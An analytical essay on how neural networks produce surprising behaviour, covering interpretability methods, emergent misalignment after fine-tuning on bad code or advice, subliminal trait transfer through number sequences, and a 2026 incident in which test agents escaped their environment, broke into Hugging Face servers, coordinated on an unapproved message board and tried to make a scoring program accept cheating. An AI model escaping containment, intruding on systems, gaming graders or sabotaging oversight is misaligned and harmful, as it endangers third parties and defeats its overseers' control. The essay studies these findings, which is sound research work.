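The lens also has limits. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or fragment, and it may miss a well-practised computation. Some of its readings make no sense to people. Because it averages over a thousand prompts, it shows an activation's usual effect better than its effect in an unusual context. Gurnee and colleagues think it would be useful for flagging conversations for review, but they don't claim it is enough to monitor a model for dangerous plans.

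### More than one explanation

Even after long study, researchers may find several explanations that fit the same behaviour. In the "hot dog" example, the score was 0 with neither word, 0.1 with either word alone and 0.9 with both. One explanation is that each word adds 0.1 and the pair adds another 0.7. Another is that each word adds 0.8 and the network subtracts 0.7 once if at least one word is present, which gives 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 for one word and 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9 for both. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, but each word's own contribution is 0.1 in the first and 0.8 in the second.

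Researchers who use Harsanyi interactions have to choose between such accounts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) allows both kinds of term and picks the combination whose effects have the smallest total size, ignoring their signs. Here the totals are 0.9 and 2.3, so the method would pick the first account. Preferring the simpler account is reasonable, but the method then finds few interactions partly because it looks for an account with few. Its choice isn't evidence that the network computes the score that way.

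Attribution graphs have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and drew graphs with two kinds of dictionary. The graph made with a separate dictionary for each layer included a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another. The graph made with a cross-layer dictionary merged the seven into features at the first layer and showed no such strengthening. If the strengthening happens in the model, the simpler graph is wrong about how the model works, although both graphs lead to the same answer.

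Researchers have also described how models do addition in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues describe rough rules, such as "the answer ends in 5" and "the answer is around 92". Kantamneni and Tegmark describe something more like a set of clocks, in which the model represents numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100 and combines the results. Ameisen and colleagues think the two accounts are largely consistent, but some of the features they found, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, don't fit the clock description. They acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

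A disagreement of this kind matters only when the two explanations predict different results for some change an engineer might make. Otherwise they are like the same distance given in miles and in kilometres. When the predictions differ, an experiment can help to decide between the explanations. But researchers have to find a network's parts and interactions together, so a mistake about one can hide a mistake about the other.

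### How long an explanation takes

A trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanism in an attribution graph within ten minutes. Lindsey and colleagues say that working out the overall picture usually takes one or two hours, and testing it takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a similar figure of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. That doesn't include training the dictionary.

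| Method | What people can learn | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi interactions | Which inputs affect a score jointly | Over a million runs to test every group in a 20-word sentence |
| Attribution graphs | Part of the chain from input to answer, on about a quarter of prompts | One or two hours for each graph, plus testing |
| Weight-sparse models | A short circuit for a simple task | Training a special model first, then finding the circuit |
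| J-lens | Some of the concepts present, but not how they interact | Almost none once someone has built the tables |

Each attribution graph explains one fragment of an answer. At an hour per graph, a reply of 500 fragments would take one person about three months of full-time work. Most fragments are of no interest and could be skipped, but someone would have to know which ones to examine. A method like this is too slow for a supervisor who has a few minutes to approve an action, but a company investigating an accident or deciding whether to release a model might be able to use it.

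Studying past interactions could still help people understand new ones as they happen, if it taught them patterns they could recognise. Studying the Davis-Besse incident might have done this for the operators at Three Mile Island. The same could work for networks if the same features and circuits kept appearing. Some do, such as the circuit linking "Dallas" to "Austin", which appears in different models. But when Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", they could not find a single feature active on all twelve. A researcher who had learned how the model chose that word in one sentence would have had to look for different features in another.

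## Do surprising behaviours come from interactions inside the network?

If people can seldom follow a network's interactions as they happen, they may discover a complex interaction only when the network surprises them. But a network can also surprise people without its parts affecting one another in unexpected ways. It may have learned a regularity in its training data that nobody had noticed, as the program for recognising criminals apparently learned to recognise smiles. Or it may receive an input unlike anything in its training data and give an answer that training had done nothing to correct.

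These explanations can overlap, because a network always uses interactions between its parts to turn what it has learned into an answer. They still lead to different expectations:

| Explanation of the surprise | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| An unnoticed regularity in the data | Other capable networks learn the same behaviour from the same data, and removing the regularity removes the behaviour. |
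| Inputs unlike the training data | The behaviour gets worse as inputs get further from the training data. |
| Interactions inside the network | The behaviour depends on the particular network as well as the data, and changing one part alters the effect of another in ways that the best account of the parts did not predict. |

Two discoveries from 2025 make good test cases. Both involve fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.

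### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. When asked for its philosophical views, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in January 2026.

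Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. The rate depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that the 20 per cent comes from eight questions, and that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

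They also ran two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code when the requests said it was for teaching. The effect of the insecure code therefore depended on its apparent purpose, which is an interaction by the measure I = y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀. If secure code written for teaching would also have left the rate at zero, I is about 0 − 20 − 0 + 0, or −20 percentage points.

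However, the interaction is between two properties of the training data, and it isn't hard to understand. Someone who writes flawed code for a security class is being helpful, while someone who slips it into a customer's program is not. The controls suggest that the model learned something about the intentions behind the answers, which would be a regularity in the data even though Betley and colleagues did not set out to teach it.

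It is less clear whether experts could have predicted the result. Betley and colleagues found it by accident. An anonymous blog post summarising later research, Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), says that AI safety experts failed to predict it in a preregistered survey, though this evidence is second-hand. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a model even on harmless examples could make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. That gave some warning, but volunteering harmful advice is a much bigger change in behaviour than refusing less often.

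### A few directions inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI first tested whether the effect was limited to code. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of the model on correct or incorrect answers. Only the incorrect answers produced broad misalignment, and they did so in every subject. One copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply result from fine-tuning undoing that training.

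Wang and colleagues then used a sparse dictionary of 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on their test questions. To see which of these affected the model's behaviour, they added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and subtracted it from those of the misaligned models. Ten features had the strongest effects. The strongest of these was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

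They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, when it first learned to predict text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthened the features for villains, because villains are more likely to give such advice and so strengthening these features lowered the loss. The same features also affect how the model answers other questions, so its behaviour changed on every subject.

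Other research also points to a small internal change. Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models, in some cases with the simplest possible kind of adjustment to a single table of weights. Soligo, Turner and colleagues then averaged a misaligned model's activations separately for harmful and harmless answers, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Adding this direction to an ordinary model's activations made it misaligned, and removing the direction from several misaligned models made them behave better.

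Nadaf looked for such a structure before any fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once after describing its author as reckless and once after describing the author as careful. The model's activations differed between the two readings in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

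These results fit Wang and colleagues' explanation, but Nadaf tested only one model, and removing the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The model may have stayed free of broad misalignment partly because it learned so little from the examples. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the control result that makes the original finding striking. His models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time after training on the same code presented as teaching material.

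### A common-mode connection or a simple cause?

The toxic persona feature matches Perrow's description of a common-mode connection quite well. It affects answers about money, health and politics, so disturbing it changes all of them, just as one failed chip sent false warnings to several American command posts. Developers who fine-tuned a model on code had no reason to check its advice about money.

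But common-mode connections are only a sign that a system may have complex interactions. Wang and colleagues describe a short sequence in which training strengthens one group of features, and those features change many answers. Nobody had anticipated this, but most people can understand it as soon as they hear it. It also has a single starting point, like the Fermi reactor accident, which Perrow classed as a component failure accident. If this were the full explanation, emergent misalignment would have a simple mechanism.

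*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions associated with misalignment in copies of one model that had been fine-tuned on different data. The direction in the copy trained on bad medical advice was similar to the one in the copy trained on bad financial advice (cosine 0.77), but almost at right angles to the one in the copy trained on insecure code (cosine −0.04). The medical-advice copy gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code copy's direction raised it to 15.28 per cent.

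An engineer who relied on misalignment having one general direction could therefore have more than tripled the problem while trying to fix it. This is a better example of an unexpected interaction than the original discovery, because it contradicts a belief based on careful research, and Li and colleagues don't explain in detail why it happens.

Their main argument is that emergent misalignment is predictable. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data by

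distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where h is the original model's activations on the prompt and cos(h, μ) is the cosine of the angle between h and μ, the average of its activations on the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that distance put the answers in perfect order. This counts against the explanation that the test questions were simply too unlike the fine-tuning data, since in that case the distant prompts should have caused the most trouble.

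The figure makes the effect look more predictable than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result. More importantly, an engineer can use distance to predict which prompts will be worst affected only after learning that a dataset causes misalignment. Secure programming examples would presumably lie at about the same distance from those prompts, yet they cause no misalignment.

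Li and colleagues also added random text fragments to the ends of questions, which hardly changed the questions' meaning. Depending on the fragment, the harmfulness of answers to the same question varied by an average of 51.5 to 74.1 points on a 100-point scale. Distance barely predicted this variation. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' behaviour predicted it better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but nobody could have calculated that direction before the fine-tuning. So a model's broad tendency after fine-tuning may have a fairly simple cause, even though its answer to a particular question depends on combinations that nobody would think to test.

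### Subliminal learning

The second discovery, called subliminal learning, is harder to explain by what the data contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. They told a teacher model to love cats, for example, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than before.

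Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. A student model trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even after Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, according to Nature Asia's summary of that paper (2026). Developers often train one model on another's output and filter out anything objectionable, but subliminal learning means that a dataset that looks clean may still be unsafe to use.

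The transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, for instance when both were GPT-4.1. The numbers must contain some statistical trace of the teacher's preference, but if that trace were just another unnoticed regularity in data, linking the numbers to cats in general, other capable models should have been able to learn it too. The link seems instead to depend on a particular network's weights, as we would expect from the third explanation in the table.

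Zur and colleagues have suggested that this connection could arise because the directions for different text fragments overlap, so that making "owl" more likely may also make "087" slightly more likely. A teacher model that prefers owls would then write "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student with the same overlaps would become more likely to write "owl" as it learned to write "087". If this is right, subliminal learning is a case of interference affecting a model's behaviour. Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they left out of the training the few places where the teacher's choice of number differed from what a model without the preference would have predicted.

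Both proposals come up in Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which also shows how fragile the effect can be. LoRA is a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves a table of weights W₀ as it is and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Training adjusts only the narrow tables B and A, while α sets the size of the correction. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can use. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at a middling rank, which differed from animal to animal. It was weak or absent at very low and very high ranks, and it vanished when they trained all the weights directly. Perhaps a student with few directions has to imitate the teacher's numbers through something else the network already represents, whereas one with more freedom can learn the numbers without it.

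The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students of a wolf-loving teacher with a system prompt that introduced the model as either Qwen (its real name) or ChatGPT. They then asked each student for its favourite animal under both prompts. The table gives the percentage of answers at rank 32 that mentioned wolves.

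| | Asked as Qwen | Asked as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned as Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 |
| Fine-tuned as ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 |

Changing the name in the question lowered the rate by 30.5 percentage points in one student and raised it by 95 in the other. Most of the effect remained when Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", and almost none remained when they applied it everywhere else. This is an interaction between a name in the prompt and a change in the weights, so a tester who used a different prompt could easily miss the preference.

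### Replications and limits

More recent experiments show that subliminal learning can pass on more than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on unrelated data. Other students learned from number sequences to cheat at a game, and tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of episodes. The students never did as well as their teachers, and on one task the training worked properly only when the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for each possible output.

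The transferred trait isn't always the intended one. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often chose the wolverine. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), traits spread to similar traits in clusters, and a student may pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that 53 of 56 students trained on numbers came to represent images as closer to the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated the trait, although students of owl-hating teachers hardly ever named the owl as their favourite animal. Students may therefore be picking up something closer to the topic of owls than a liking for them.

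A simpler account is that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its activations. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) takes its title from this idea. Beyond Owls tested it and found that a steering vector alone did as well as the student on one task. On letter counting, the best vector reached 48.8 per cent, which accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

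Researchers can also partly predict how well a trait will transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared 102 teacher models that preferred dogs, using one small model as the receiving model. The strength of a teacher's preference explained 73.8 per cent of the variation in how their students ranked. In other receiving models, it explained only 12.2 to 43.8 per cent. To predict how much will transfer, a developer therefore needs to know about the receiving network as well as the teacher.

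Subliminal learning is probably the best evidence so far that a surprising behaviour can come from interactions inside a network. It contradicted an assumption people relied on, nobody can see the connection by reading the numbers, and the result depends on which network is trained on them. But the explanation in terms of overlapping directions is still a hypothesis. If a single steering vector explained most cases, the interaction would be unexpected but not especially complicated.

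### Do the failures recur?

Downer's comparison offers another test. He expects accidents that come from false beliefs to recur and to teach engineers something, and he expects normal accidents to do neither. For neural networks, recurrence is informative only if it happens in networks that developers trained separately. Every copy of a model has the same weights and will normally respond to the same input in much the same way, so even a very unusual combination of features would recur in every copy. By contrast, a reactor identical to the one at Three Mile Island would not have had the same valves closed on the same day.

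Emergent misalignment passes this stricter test. Li and colleagues produced it in models from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families, and Wang and colleagues in OpenAI's. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment rates of 16.67 to 35 per cent across models and subjects. In every model, fine-tuning strengthened the same kinds of feature, including ones for manipulation and mockery, and weakened ones for refusal and empathy. However, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that putting harmful examples in the prompt, without changing any weights, produced little or no misalignment in most of the publicly available models it tested.

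Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, a level at which their ordinary tests still showed no misalignment. Developers could use the feature as an early warning, much as a water-level gauge would have warned the operators at Three Mile Island. Misalignment was also easy to reverse, as about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it.

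By Downer's test, emergent misalignment looks much more like the result of a false belief (that narrow training has narrow effects) than like a normal accident. But Qi and colleagues' earlier finding makes it debatable whether that belief was ever well founded enough for the failure to count as epistemic in Downer's strict sense.

Researchers have found subliminal learning in Qwen, Gemma and GPT models, but Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1. The general phenomenon recurs, and it has changed what people believe about filtered data. But the particular connections, such as the one between a number and an animal, seem to differ from network to network, so we learn little about one network's connections by studying another's. Networks could therefore share a type of interaction whose details are new in each network.

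### The agent incidents of 2026

Surprising behaviour has also caused harm outside controlled fine-tuning experiments. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, agents running on them got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

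In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to one very capable research model and describes the agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. The company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). We can conclude from this that the model had a tendency its developers didn't want, but not whether that tendency came from an interaction between its features, a regularity in its training, or something else.

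Interactions between the agents were another part of the cause. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. The three then published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, says that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. These interactions were unplanned in the plainest sense, because the developers had intended the agents to work separately. Investigators could establish this from the agents' messages, without examining any features inside the network.

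The test environment contributed too. The agents were running with fewer safeguards than usual, and Greenblatt says the agents spent days trying to get the test's scoring program to accept cheating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI's planned remedies cover network security, monitoring, model training and incident response, so the company evidently didn't think any one of these was the whole problem.

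The incident would probably not have met Perrow's strict standard for a normal accident. The behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, and Axios reports that the company acknowledged early signals that could have led it to act sooner. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. Similar failures at three companies seem more likely to have a shared cause than to be a coincidence. That cause might be a similarity in how the companies train models, how they test them, or both.

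One possible cause inside the models is that they had learned to cheat during training. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on programming tests became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though they showed no misalignment on the main set of questions. Nobody has shown that this happened in the OpenAI incident. To find out, according to METR's recommendations as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, they would also train models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour still appeared. If removing the episodes of cheating stopped the behaviour, a regularity in the training data would be the most likely explanation. If the behaviour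 persisted, the researchers would have more reason to look for the cause in interactions among the model's parts or among the agents.
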